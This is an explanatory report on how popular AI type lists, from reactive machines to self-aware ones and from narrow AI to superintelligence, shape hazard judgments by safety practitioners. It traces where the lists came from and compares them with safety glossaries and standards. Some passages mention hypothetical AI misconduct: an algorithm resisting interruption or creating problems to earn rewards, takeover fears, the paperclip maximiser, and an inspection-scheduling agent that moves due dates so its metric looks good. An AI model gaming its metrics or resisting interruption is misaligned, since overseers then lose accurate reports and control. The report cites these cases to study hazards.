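# How popular lists of AI types shape risk judgments by safety practitioners outside AI research

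## What are the popular lists of AI types, and why would a safety engineer use one?

An AI type list is a short, popular scheme that sorts AI systems into a few kinds or stages according to the abilities people credit them with. (The academic term is "folk capability taxonomy".) Of the two most common lists, one runs from reactive machines to self-aware ones, and the other from narrow AI to superintelligence. Technology vendors, course providers and universities publish these lists to introduce AI to people outside the field. Some of those people manage safety at fuel depots, factories and building sites, and have to decide what could go wrong when their site starts using an AI system.

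Suppose a supplier offers a fuel depot a program that schedules deliveries and opens and closes valves. Before it goes live, someone at the depot has to ask what kind of thing it is and what it could do wrong. *Exploring Approaches to Keep an AI-Enabled Workplace Safe for Workers*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, asks more generally who should assure that a workplace AI system is safe and how a safety practitioner could build the evidence for using it.

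AI is "rapidly becoming operational" in workplace safety programmes, and 90% of safety professionals agree that it needs guardrails, according to *NSC, Wolters Kluwer Enablon Report Finds Adoption of AI Growing Rapidly* (2026), an announcement by the National Safety Council, an American safety nonprofit. The trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2026) reported gaps in AI literacy among the same professionals and a lack of clear company policies. In *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace*, a piece from the US institute for occupational safety research, Sadowski and Howard (2025) call the term "artificial intelligence" vague and prefer "trained algorithm". A list of four types, each with a familiar example, looks like a quick way to make the term clearer.

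A safety practitioner here is someone outside AI research whose job is to find and control hazards in a workplace, plant, product or service. Process safety engineers keep fuels and chemicals inside their tanks and pipes. Occupational health and safety staff deal with falls, fumes, strain and stress. Functional safety engineers work on protection that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?* gives the example of a sensor that cuts the power to a motor before its windings overheat; heat-resistant insulation guards against the same hazard but isn't functional safety, because it doesn't respond to an input. Product regulators and financial supervisors also judge systems that other people built, so evidence about them is useful for comparison.

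### The two lists

The four types come from a 2016 article by the AI researcher Arend Hintze, which the robotics site Robohub republished that year as *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings*. The other list sorts AI by breadth and level of ability. Narrow AI does defined tasks, general AI would handle a broad range of tasks, and superintelligent AI would surpass people. The descriptions and examples below come from IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence*, TechTarget's *The different types of AI explained*, and explainers by the course provider Coursera and by Syracuse University.

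| List | Type | Description | Examples | Exists today, according to these sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four types | Reactive machines | Respond to present input and keep no memory | Deep Blue (chess), Netflix recommendations, spam filters | Yes |
| | Limited memory | Use past data as well as present data | Self-driving cars, chatbots, industrial robots | Yes |
| | Theory of mind | Would understand the thoughts and emotions of others | None working; IBM mentions "emotion AI" in development | No |
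| | Self-awareness | Would have a sense of self and, in most versions, consciousness | None | No |
| Narrow, general and superintelligent | Narrow AI | Does a specific task or a limited range of tasks | Siri, Alexa, self-driving cars, ChatGPT | Yes |
| | General AI | Would learn and perform any intellectual task a human can | None | No |
| | Superintelligent AI | Would surpass human cognitive abilities | None | No |

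Many publishers combine the two lists. Built In's *7 Types of Artificial Intelligence* puts all seven types in a single list. IBM groups reactive and limited-memory machines under narrow AI, theory of mind under general AI, and self-awareness under superintelligence. These combined lists are not fully consistent about self-aware AI. Built In gives it "human-level intelligence", which would put it one level lower than IBM does. TechTarget describes self-aware AI as on a par with human intelligence, but also includes self-awareness in its definition of superintelligence. It adds that nobody yet knows whether general intelligence and self-awareness go together.

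The lists also classify their examples loosely. Some pages present Netflix's recommendations as a reactive machine, a type with no memory, although the same pages explain that the recommendations draw on a customer's viewing history. Coursera mentions self-driving cars under both reactive machines and limited memory. IBM classes ChatGPT as narrow AI, describing it as limited to the single task of text-based chat, but that description is out of date now that people use it to write and run software. Sources differ on where narrow AI stops and general AI begins, and a reader who wants to classify a real product will get different answers from different pages.

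For safety, where the lists place goals matters more than any of this. Under the self-aware type, Syracuse University raises the worry that AI could act against human interests, and describes people having to coexist with machines that have "their own goals and perspectives". Lenovo's *Understanding the 4 Types of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also makes forming and revising goals a mark of self-aware AI, which it treats as hypothetical. Someone reading quickly could conclude that no existing system pursues goals. But IBM's description of limited-memory AI, which does exist, includes choosing the course of action most likely to achieve a desired outcome, so a careful reader could still reach the correct conclusion.

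### Hazard, risk and demand

Safety practitioners' own vocabulary is more exact than the lists. The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and risk as a combination of how probable and how severe the harm would be. *Understanding risk assessment*, from the British professional body IOSH, uses a wet floor to separate the two. Closing off the floor makes a slip less likely, while cleaning up the spill removes the hazard.

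A fuel tank has the same structure with more at stake. On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England, was filling with petrol. *Buncefield*, an account by the British regulators in the COMAH Competent Authority, describes two level controls. A gauge displayed the level in the control room and set off alarms that staff relied on to manage the filling. An independent switch, set above those alarm levels, was meant to close the valves and sound a final alarm if the petrol rose too far. The switch provided a safety function, which is a protective action, such as an automatic shutdown, that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there.

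At 3.05 in the morning the tank's gauge stuck. Its reading stopped changing while the tank kept filling, so none of its alarms could sound. The switch also failed, because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. More than 250,000 litres escaped and the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines a demand as a plant condition or event that requires a protective system to act. The demand rate is how often demands occur. Staff noticed the earlier times the gauge stuck, but every failure brought the depot closer to needing the switch. The regulators concluded that the gauge's failings had increased dependence on the switch.

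The effect has a simple arithmetic. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* carries explanatory text from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the body that publishes the international functional safety standard. That text links the demand rate *d*, the hazard rate *h* (how often the dangerous event gets through) and the average probability that the safety function fails on demand, PFD. For a function that seldom has to act, the relation is roughly

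*h* = *d* × PFD.

If a switch fails on one demand in a hundred, the tank overflows about once in a thousand years when a demand comes every ten years, and about once in a century when a demand comes every year. The standard IEC 61508 sets the boundary between low and high demand at one demand a year, according to *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), from the testing company Intertek. A household smoke alarm falls well below that boundary. Above it, engineers rate the function by its dangerous failures per hour rather than its failures per demand.

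A change in the ordinary controls can therefore raise the risk even if the safety function stays the same. A sticking gauge raises it this way, and the depot's new valve-control program would too if it ran tanks closer to full.

### Competence, experience and self-knowledge

The lists use "self-aware" to cover several properties. IBM's definition includes understanding one's own internal conditions, as well as having emotions, needs and beliefs. Hintze's article treats consciousness and self-awareness as the same thing. When judging a hazard, it helps to consider these properties separately.

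Goal-directed competence is the ability to choose actions that bring about a given outcome in varied circumstances, whether or not the chooser feels anything. Consciousness is subjective experience, such as pain or the look of red. Functional self-knowledge is information a system uses about itself and its situation, for instance that its battery is low or that somebody is testing it.

A thermostat has a little of the first. It compares the room's temperature with a set temperature and turns the heating on or off, but it can do nothing else if the boiler breaks. If it also had a sensor that detected its own low battery and switched it to a power-saving mode, it would gain a little functional self-knowledge without getting better at heating the room. Few people would suppose that either version feels cold.

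A chess program is far more competent, but only at chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, predicted possible moves for both sides and picked the best it could find. Robohub emphasizes that it ignored nearly everything before the present position. It beat Kasparov without needing a concept of itself or a desire to win, yet the four-type list places it at the lowest level.

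People usually have all of these properties, which may be why the properties seem to belong together. But even people can have some without the others. Someone with a high fever may feel a great deal and be unable to plan even a simple task.

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with limited human input. It must be competent, and it often works better with some functional self-knowledge, such as a record of which steps it has finished and which tools it may use. Neither shows whether it is conscious. The four types don't include agents, so a practitioner would probably classify one as limited memory, along with the customer service chatbot.

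### What a classification does in safety work

Hazard identification is the stage of a safety study at which a team lists what could go wrong, before anyone estimates or controls the risks. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard handbook, says that once a team has identified the hazards "the battle is more than half won". The European Union's machinery rules require a manufacturer to set the limits of the machine, including foreseeable misuse, then identify the hazards, then estimate and evaluate the risks, and then remove or reduce them. If the team misses a hazard at the second step, nobody will estimate its risk or, except by luck, control it.

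Teams usually start from a list or a set of prompts when they look for hazards. IOSH offers beginners six common groups of hazard, starting with mechanical ones. HSE, the British workplace regulator, tells employers in *Steps needed to manage risk* to consider maintenance, cleaning and changes in production as well as routine work. Chemical plants use the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a team questions every part of a process with a series of guide words to find departures from the design (AIChE, 2024). For the flow of petrol into Tank 912, the guide word "more" would lead the team to ask what happens if fuel arrives faster than the staff expect. Shortly before the Buncefield explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors knowing. Nobody had carried out a risk assessment of the control room's operations.

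Much like a set of guide words, a classification determines which questions a team asks first, and it can also determine which ones the team never asks. The four types lead a practitioner to ask whether a system has memory, whether it understands people and whether it is aware of itself. The question about memory can be useful. Syracuse University points out that some models keep retraining themselves in use while others stay fixed, and a system that changes after its tests is a familiar problem for engineers. But no row covers what outcome the system pursues, how well it does so, or which valves it can move.

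This may do little harm. A practitioner might learn the four types as vocabulary, soon forget them and run the HAZOP as usual. Sadowski and Howard report the view that familiar exposure assessment methods can detect the effect of an algorithmic system even when its characteristics are unknown. Where those methods are sound, classifying the software poorly may do no harm.

### The hypothesis

Safety practitioners may wrongly tie danger to self-awareness or to some future type of AI, when it depends more on what a system pursues, how competently it does so and what it can act on. The lists are causing this error only if three things are true, and each could be false.

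1. **Practitioners meet the lists.** Courses, guidance and professional documents can show this, and the National Safety Council's *AI Glossary for Safety & Health Professionals* already includes narrow and general AI. A definition in a glossary is still weaker evidence than a record of who read it and what they remembered.

2. **The lists change their judgments.** The direct test would give two groups of practitioners the same description of a system, show one group a type list or label, and compare the hazards each group wrote down and the order in which it ranked them. If the two sets looked alike, the lists would be harmless furniture.

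3. **The changed judgments are worse.** This needs a yardstick outside the list, such as hazards known from real incidents, or a thorough study of the same plant by a separate team. A list might even improve matters, by turning a nervous team away from film robots and back to the software it has actually bought. The hypothesis predicts the opposite: that practitioners who use a list will miss more of the hazards arising from a system's goals, competence and access to equipment, or will put them too far down the page.

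## Where did the lists come from, and how did they spread?

The two lists have separate origins, and neither started as a way of judging danger. The list from narrow AI to superintelligence grew out of a dispute among philosophers about whether a computer program could have a mind, and its meaning has changed several times since. The list of four types comes from a magazine article in which Hintze, a researcher, complained that the American government had overlooked his field. Consultants, software companies and course providers then passed both lists on, often without saying where they came from. Several of them also moved desires and goals up to the self-aware level, where Hintze hadn't put them, and this change matters for safety.

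### Searle's question about minds

The terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" come from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) defined weak AI as the view that the computer is a tool for studying the mind, for instance by helping researchers state and test their hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI was the much bolder claim that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Searle had no objection to weak AI and wrote the paper to attack strong AI.

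Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story doesn't mention this. Supporters of strong AI held that the program understood the story. Searle replied by imagining himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of English rules for handing back certain symbols in response to others. With good enough rules, his answers would look just like a native speaker's, but he still wouldn't understand a word. He argued that a computer running Schank's program has nothing more than he has in the room.

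Some critics answered that the whole system understands Chinese, even if the man inside it doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise all the rules and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers have argued about this ever since.

In Searle's sense, "strong" AI is the claim that a system understands, however much or little it can do. Anyone who claimed that Schank's program understood restaurants was making a claim of strong AI, though the program would count as extremely narrow today. The man in the room performs as well as any Chinese speaker but understands no Chinese. If his slips of paper controlled the valves at a fuel depot, his understanding would make no difference to whether a tank overfilled.

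By the early 2000s, a standard textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, had adjusted the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI." Its chapter *Philosophical Foundations* defined the weak AI hypothesis as the claim that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and the strong hypothesis as the claim that such machines would actually be thinking. Russell and Norvig reported that most AI researchers take the weak hypothesis for granted and "don't care about the strong AI hypothesis" as long as their programs work. They compared asking whether machines can think to asking whether machines can swim. English speakers don't say that a submarine swims, while Russian speakers do use the equivalent verb for ships, and neither habit affects the work of a naval engineer. But Russell and Norvig thought that people could ignore the question of machine minds and still pay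 attention to what machines do, and they wrote that all AI researchers should be concerned with the ethical implications of their work.

### From minds to breadth of tasks

Researchers who wanted to build more versatile machines needed a different contrast. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, used "narrow AI" for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess or medical diagnosis. They thought this described the vast bulk of the field. Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up the term from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The opposite term is "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in IBM's online explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, report that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested it to Goertzel and that a 2007 book of that name made it popular.

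Unlike Searle's distinction, the contrast between narrow and general AI is only about the range of tasks a system can perform. It later entered official vocabularies, including the international standard ISO/IEC 22989.

Superintelligence joined the list by a different route. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a wide readership in 2014. The book's influence shows in the comments that the White House collected on AI in 2016. MIRI, an AI safety research institute, published a selection of them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). In one, the computer scientist Stephen Smith wrote on behalf of the field's main American association that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom's book presented it, and that prominent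 people from other fields had been reinforcing the idea in the media.

The blogger Tim Urban published an early and widely read version of the full three-level list. *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) divided AI into "calibers" called artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). Within four months, Muehlhauser (2015) wrote in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* that Urban's two posts were "probably now among the most-read introductions to the topic". By 2016 the list had reached policy documents. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, used all three of Urban's abbreviations in a submission to the White House.

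Urban also took the list to managers, in a talk at the Wharton business school. The write-up in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, credits the classification of today's AI as narrow to unnamed "experts". Urban warned the audience not to imagine a robot that turns evil. His example of danger was a machine whose only aim is to make paper clips. It becomes extremely capable and uses up everything within reach, including people, for their atoms. The machine is dangerous because it pursues its goal competently, regardless of any feelings. The three-level list need not mislead anyone about hazards, but people can easily repeat it without this explanation. Shopify, an e-commerce company, describes all three levels for shopkeepers but mentions only people's hopes for superintelligence.

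### How "strong AI" came to mean two things

Urban's definitions also helped mix the old terms with the new ones. Urban noted that people sometimes call narrow AI "weak AI" and general AI "strong AI". By 2022, Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* gave "strong AI" as another name for AGI, while noting that some academic sources reserve the term for programs that are sentient or conscious.

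Some writers used the old and new meanings of "strong AI" and "weak AI" at once, which caused more trouble than a simple change of meaning would have. IBM's *What is strong AI?* (2021) treats strong AI and AGI as the same thing, a hypothetical AI with intelligence and self-awareness equal to a human's that could also solve an unlimited range of problems. It contrasts this with weak or narrow AI, such as Siri, and adds that over time strong AI "develops a human-like consciousness instead of simulating it, like weak AI". Taken literally, this would mean that Siri simulates consciousness. The same explainer also summarises Searle's Chinese room, so the two meanings appear within a few paragraphs of each other.

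IBM's newer explainer contradicts the older one, and both are still online. Bergmann and Downie write that strong AI and AGI "are not mere synonyms", since strong AI is about having a conscious mind and AGI is about performance across tasks. They attribute the confusion to the common assumption that general intelligence either requires consciousness or produces it.

Academics merge the terms as well. Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024), in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, credit Searle with the distinction but define strong or general AI by breadth, as the mechanical replication of every human intellectual function. Their main subject is the stories people tell about AI. Strong AI narratives give it human-like faculties such as consciousness, or imagine future conflicts between people and machines, while weak AI narratives deal with how existing systems work and what they do. Bory and colleagues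 argue that scholars and the public pay too much attention to the strong kind. They call weakness and narrowness "deceitful concepts" in light of the effects that systems with these labels have. They read texts and discussed cases but did not measure how readers react, so their work gives only a plausible reason to worry that the label "weak AI" might mislead a safety engineer about a product.

One of their cases resembles the kind of error this report is about. By 2022, Google had assigned an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check a language model called LaMDA for discriminatory or hateful speech. While talking with it, Lemoine became convinced that the model was sentient, and he wrote to colleagues that it wanted to be heard. He had been asked to look for one kind of harm and became absorbed in whether the system had a mind. Nothing in the case suggests that a type list was the cause.

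People also linked danger to consciousness before the four types existed. In MIRI's selection, Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI because they rest on "the idea that machines can obtain sentience". Bostrom's submission to the same inquiry shows that they don't have to, because it listed research problems that could arise in an algorithm that isn't sentient. These included how to keep an algorithm from resisting interruption when it is trying to maximise its reward, and how to stop it from causing problems in order to earn rewards for solving them. If a safety practitioner today shares Day's view, the four types may have reinforced it, but they can't have been its only source.

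### What Hintze was arguing

The White House published its conclusions in October 2016 in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council. In the passages MIRI quotes, the council separated narrow from general AI, saw "a broad chasm" between them, and expected general AI to be decades away. It advised that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, and that the best way to prepare was to address the security, privacy and safety risks that already existed.

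Hintze wrote his article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, in reply to this report. He approved of its scepticism about sentient machines but complained that it dealt almost entirely with machine learning, which he called "the boring kind of AI", and that it dismissed his own branch in half a sentence. Hintze evolves AI systems by putting virtual creatures in a simulated environment, selecting those that perform best and letting them produce the next generation.

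Hintze used the four types to support this argument. They differ in how much of the world a machine has an internal model of. A reactive machine deals only with the present. Limited memory adds the recent past, theory of mind adds the thoughts and feelings of others, and self-awareness adds the machine itself. Hintze put AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, at the lowest level along with Deep Blue.

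The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that engineers should stick to reactive machines, because people are bad at programming accurate models of the world. Hintze agreed that such models are hard to program, but proposed using evolution so that machines could build their own. The types therefore describe what his research had yet to achieve. He wrote that "we need to overcome the boundaries" between them, and ended by urging researchers to work on memory, learning and decisions based on experience.

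He didn't treat the number four as a discovery. After describing limited memory, he remarked that "we might stop here" and draw a single line between existing machines and future ones, but he thought it better to be more specific. He cited no earlier scheme with the same four types and gave no test for telling them apart. But he also wrote of "the four different types of artificial intelligence", as if readers might already know them, and called self-awareness "the final step of AI development". This wording gave later writers some basis for presenting the list as an established series of stages.

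In describing the fourth and last type, Hintze moved directly from a machine that represents itself to one that is conscious, writing that consciousness "is also called 'self-awareness' for a reason". He illustrated self-awareness by contrasting "I want that item" with "I know I want that item". Only the second involves self-awareness, so on the most natural reading a machine could want something before it reached the fourth level.

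Hintze hardly discussed risk in the article. He observed that reactive machines are easy to fool but behave the same way every time, which helps make them trustworthy. He didn't describe self-aware machines as dangerous. When he wrote about danger the following year, in an essay that Scientific American republished as *What an Artificial Intelligence Researcher Fears about AI*, he didn't use the four types. He feared accidents in complex systems, misuse, bad social priorities, and a superintelligence that no longer needed people. His account of accidents would be familiar to a process safety engineer. The designers of the Titanic, the space shuttles and Chernobyl may have known the parts well, but in each system several small failures combined into a catastrophe. He argued that as AI becomes more skilled, people will give it more responsibility and the risk of unintended consequences will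 rise.

### How the author disappeared

The article spread quickly under new titles. On 15 November 2016 the World Economic Forum ran it as *The four types of AI*, with the subtitle "what you need to know". Four days later the e-learning blogger Helge Scherlund shared a reprint from the magazine Government Technology in *Understanding the Four Types of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The science site Inverse called it *The 4 Types of AI That Will Rule Our Future*, although Hintze had not predicted this. The analyst firm Constellation Research found it through Twitter and recommended it to readers in *Understanding the Four Types of #AI*. In January 2017 the radio station Michigan Public interviewed Hintze and introduced "the four distinct types". All of these named Hintze or linked to the original.

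By April 2017, a version had been published that didn't name Hintze. BetaNews' *There are four types of AI* (2017) opens with the claim that "there are actually four distinctive types". Its writer, Kayla Matthews, kept the order, the names and the example of self-driving cars, and added Kismet, a robot head built at MIT in the late 1990s, as an early example of theory of mind. Kismet isn't in Hintze's article, but it appears in two later versions, *Understanding the 4 Types of Artificial intelligence* by the consultant Marr (2021) and *Grappling with AI models* by the IT company Tata Consultancy Services. This suggests that those two derive from a rewritten version, although the texts don't prove which writer read which.

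Other details point the same way. Hintze had written that when a driver honks behind us, we assume the driver is angry because we know how we feel when we honk. Marr's version keeps the traffic but moves the anger from the other driver to a self-aware machine, which thinks "I'm feeling angry because someone cut me off in traffic". TCS's text closely resembles Naveen Joshi's *7 Types Of Artificial Intelligence*, an article by a technology executive that first ran on Forbes. Joshi sorts AI by "the degree to which an AI system can replicate human capabilities", and TCS by "the limit to which an AI device can reproduce human capabilities". TCS also introduces a clear error, saying that reactive AI "was created by Deep Blue".

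Johnson gave a looser version of the list in *4 Types of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 post on the software company BMC's blog. He compares the types to Maslow's hierarchy of human needs and has AI reach "nirvana" at the top. The comparison table shows how the main versions introduce the list.

| Version | Names Hintze | How it introduces the types | Where it puts chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaNews, 2017 | No | "four distinctive types" | Doesn't place them |
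| Johnson, 2020 | No | "4 distinct types" | Doesn't place them |
| Marr, 2021 | No | "the current system of classification" | Doesn't place them |
| Joshi, 2021 copy | No | One of two ways in which AI "is generally classified" | Limited memory |
| TCS, undated | No | "generally classified" | Doesn't place them |
| TechTarget, 2026 copy | No | "experts often categorize" | Limited memory |
| Lenovo, undated | No | "can be classified" | Limited memory |
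| Coursera, 2026 | Yes | Four types that Hintze "defined" | Doesn't place them |

Readers who know that a researcher wrote the list to defend a research programme can ask whether it suits a risk assessment. Without the author's name, "the current system of classification" sounds like something a committee agreed on. But naming the author doesn't necessarily help. The IT company CISIN credits Hintze in *The 4 Types of AI Explained*, but also calls the list a "widely accepted framework", which makes it sound even more official. *What are the 4 Types of AI?*, by the consultancy writer Friedrich, is more helpful because it traces the list to the 2016 article and explains that it sorts systems by cognitive depth.

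Popular versions of the lists also turned research goals into stages of history. Marr writes that reactive AI was the foundation from which "scientists developed the next type of AI". That is wrong, because Arthur Samuel's draughts program was already learning from its own games in the 1950s, some forty years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Coursera calls limited memory "the next type of AI in its evolution" and self-awareness the "grand finale". The certification body IABAC, in *Understanding the Four Types of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes each type as a stage in AI's evolution. The bank UBS presents the other list as three "phases" in *The evolution of artificial intelligence*. Lenovo calls every type "a different stage in the evolution of AI" in its introduction, but in its answers to common questions it recommends treating the types as a conceptual framework, because real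 systems don't always move from one type to the next.

### How wanting moved to the top level

For a safety practitioner, the most important change concerns goals. In Hintze's example, a machine could want an item without knowing that it wanted it. Later versions usually treat wanting as part of self-awareness. In BetaNews, the self-aware machine is the one that can "demonstrate desire for certain things". Matthews imagines a shopping robot that picks up an item nobody ordered because it remembers that its owner is running out, and that feels excited about the special offer. Joshi gives self-aware AI needs, beliefs and "potentially desires of its own", Marr gives it "desires, needs, and emotions", and TCS gives it human-like "demands, aspirations, and emotions". In TechTarget's version, it mimics human desires and needs. Lenovo also places goals at this level.

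Coursera replaces Hintze's two sentences with two thoughts that a self-aware AI might have: "I know I am hungry" and "I want to eat lasagna because it's my favourite food". The first keeps Hintze's point, but the second simply states a desire, which Hintze had treated as something that needs no self-awareness.

Matthews's robot shows why existing products may have goals. Even without its excitement, the robot could buy an item nobody had ordered, using only a stock record, a shopping budget and an instruction to keep the cupboard full.

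Explicit statements about danger are less common. Joshi makes the strongest one, calling self-aware AI the type "that doomsayers of the technology are wary of" because it could develop ideas like self-preservation and plot to take over. The training company Edureka writes "Let's just pray" that machines never reach this level. Johnson expects that people would have to negotiate terms with a self-aware AI, and leaves open whether the result would be good or bad. Marr and Coursera don't describe any of the four types as particularly dangerous. The suspected error has two parts, that goals belong to a future type of AI and that danger does too, and the texts support the first part more consistently.

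### Seven types and no place for agents

Joshi's article also combined the two lists and numbered the types from one to seven. Shopify turned the result into a question and answer, "What are the seven types of artificial intelligence?" But the types overlap: according to Joshi, every reactive or limited-memory system is also narrow AI, so each existing product belongs to at least two of the seven.

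Merging the lists produced some odd results. *AI at a Glance*, from Indian School of Business (ISB) Executive Education, places most of today's AI under narrow AI, "with functionalities ranging from reactive behaviour" up to theory of mind and self-awareness. Taken literally, this means some existing software is self-aware. The software review site G2 gives self-driving cars as an example of general AI. Hintze had put them under limited memory, Johnson sees them as the beginnings of theory of mind, and IBM calls them narrow. A safety engineer at a firm that runs driverless trucks could therefore find support for four different classifications of those trucks.

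Chatbots were easier to fit in because the meaning of limited memory had changed. Hintze meant a machine that tracks recent events while it operates and then discards the information. Joshi extended the type to any system trained on past data, and so placed nearly all existing applications in it, including chatbots. Friedrich puts today's large language models there too. However, a TechTarget video, *An explanation of the different types of AI*, classifies most machine-learning models as reactive. Under Lenovo's definitions, the same product could be either type, because a reactive machine may be a trained model that stays fixed in use, and a limited-memory machine may be one whose only memory is its training.

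Johnson calls a model reactive if it stays fixed after release and limited-memory if it keeps being retrained. Engineers can use this distinction, but the broader definition removes it.

AI agents have no agreed place in these lists. The four-type explainers from Coursera, Marr, BMC, TCS, Lenovo and TechTarget don't classify them, even though Coursera checked its sources as recently as July 2026. The newsletter First AI Movers places "agentic" systems under the heading of an unrealised future and credits them with "proto-AGI behaviors" such as planning and correcting themselves. A practitioner who follows it would group software that companies already use with things that don't exist yet.

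### Why the lists travel well

None of these texts includes the writer's reasons for choosing the list, so they have to be inferred. The most obvious reason is that the list is short, comes in a fixed order and has a famous example at the bottom. Such a list makes a good headline and would make an easy exam question. IABAC, which sells certifications, publishes an explainer on the four types, but that alone doesn't show that its candidates have to know them.

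Sellers may also find the order useful. CISIN promises executives that they will learn which type can solve their problems today and "which you should be preparing for tomorrow". An ordered list gives a consultant something to offer a client at every stage. It can also reassure people. Joshi begins with readers whom AI has made "paranoid" about a takeover and ends by telling the pessimists that it is too soon to worry about the singularity, the point at which machines rapidly surpass human intelligence.

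The list has also been hard to prove wrong. It defines limited memory broadly enough to include almost any trained system, so new products could arrive for years without anyone having to rewrite the page. The Deep Blue example doesn't need updating either, because it describes how the machine played in 1997. The explainers also offer no test for whether a machine has become self-aware.

Lenovo gives the best argument for keeping the list. It suggests that when a colleague calls a product "sentient", the types can help steer the conversation back to measurable capabilities, operating requirements and ways of checking the output. At the fuel depot, staff could then discuss which valves the new program can open instead of arguing about whether it is conscious.

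## What do safety bodies and standards tell practitioners about AI types?

Safety bodies use the popular lists less than commercial publishers do. The National Safety Council teaches readers to distinguish narrow AI from general AI, and the international standard for AI terms includes both categories. Hintze's four types appear in a French scheme for assessing AI products and in a paper on financial supervision. The main guidance for safety practitioners sorts AI by technology or by use, or doesn't sort it at all. Most of this guidance warns about wrong answers, poor data and loss of oversight. Much less of it mentions that a system could do harm by pursuing its goal well.

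### Narrow and general AI in a safety glossary

In its 2026 glossary for safety and health professionals, the National Safety Council defines narrow AI, or weak AI, as systems for specific, limited tasks and says it "does not possess general understanding or consciousness". The Council calls general AI hypothetical and defines it as the popular lists do. The glossary has no entries for superintelligence or the four types.

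Consciousness doesn't belong in a definition based on the range of tasks a system can do. A camera system that checks whether workers are wearing helmets would be just as narrow if it were conscious. The Council seems to have kept part of Searle's distinction along with the word "weak", and a reader may conclude that narrow systems are the ones without minds. But the entry for general AI doesn't mention consciousness, and the glossary never links consciousness to danger.

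The Council also tells practitioners that all AI in workplaces today is narrow, and that workplace safety concerns "relate only to narrow AI, not general AI". Its reason is that talk of general AI can inflate expectations, cause "misplaced fears" and confuse policy and risk assessment. This worry is sensible, whatever the merits of the wider case for considering only present systems. A safety committee with an hour to discuss new cameras shouldn't spend it on general AI. The claim that safety concerns relate only to narrow AI is also nearly true by definition, since general AI doesn't exist and so can't injure anyone at work.

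But "narrow" then has to cover every AI product a practitioner will meet. The Council's examples include helmet detection, injury forecasting and generative AI, and it mainly warns that such systems can fail outside their training conditions. That warning is useful for a camera system that learned from daylight pictures and has to work at night, but it doesn't help with a system that does harm by carrying out its instructions within its training conditions.

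The Council lists agentic AI separately and includes acting towards goals in its definition. It suggests using agentic AI to schedule inspections, coordinate responses and run safety management platforms. It names three risks: less human oversight, unclear accountability for decisions, and errors that spread quickly between systems. All three deserve attention, but none concerns the goals the AI acts towards.

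Suppose a company tells an inspection-scheduling agent to minimize the number of overdue inspections. The agent could schedule the quick inspections first and leave a difficult tank for months, or it could move the due dates. Either way, its supervisor would see a low number. The agent would have made no error in the ordinary sense, and a practitioner relying only on the Council's three risks could easily miss the problem.

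The entry also doesn't prompt anyone to ask which records or equipment the agent can change. Other entries partly make up for this. One warns that AI errors and cyberattacks can cause physical harm when digital systems influence physical processes, and another recommends designs that default to a safe state.

The Council's entry on work intensification is the one place where it comes close to describing harm caused by the goal an AI system is given. The Council warns there that AI used to monitor, optimise and score performance can unintentionally speed up work and cut recovery time, which leads to injuries, fatigue and stress. Such a system may be doing what its owner wanted, because the owner set a target for output and overlooked workers' physical health. A reader could connect this entry to the one on agents, but the Council doesn't do so itself.

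### What the international standard contains

Writers of technical standards have had to agree on the same vocabulary. ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms that other standards can adopt. BSI published the British edition, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, in 2022. European standards bodies adopted the ISO/IEC text unchanged in June 2023, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023).

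Clause 5.2 is titled "From strong and weak AI to general and narrow AI". The wording suggests that the committee saw "general" and "narrow" as replacements for the older terms "strong" and "weak", which matches AI researchers' shift in focus from minds to breadth of tasks. The next clause is about agents, and no clause has a title about reactive machines, theory of mind or self-awareness.

The standard's definitions attribute goals to ordinary, existing systems. It defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and "takes actions to achieve its goals", and an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Neither definition requires consciousness or self-knowledge. A practitioner who started from BSI's edition would expect a valve-control program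 to have an objective, while one who started from Lenovo's explainer might expect goals only in a hypothetical self-aware machine.

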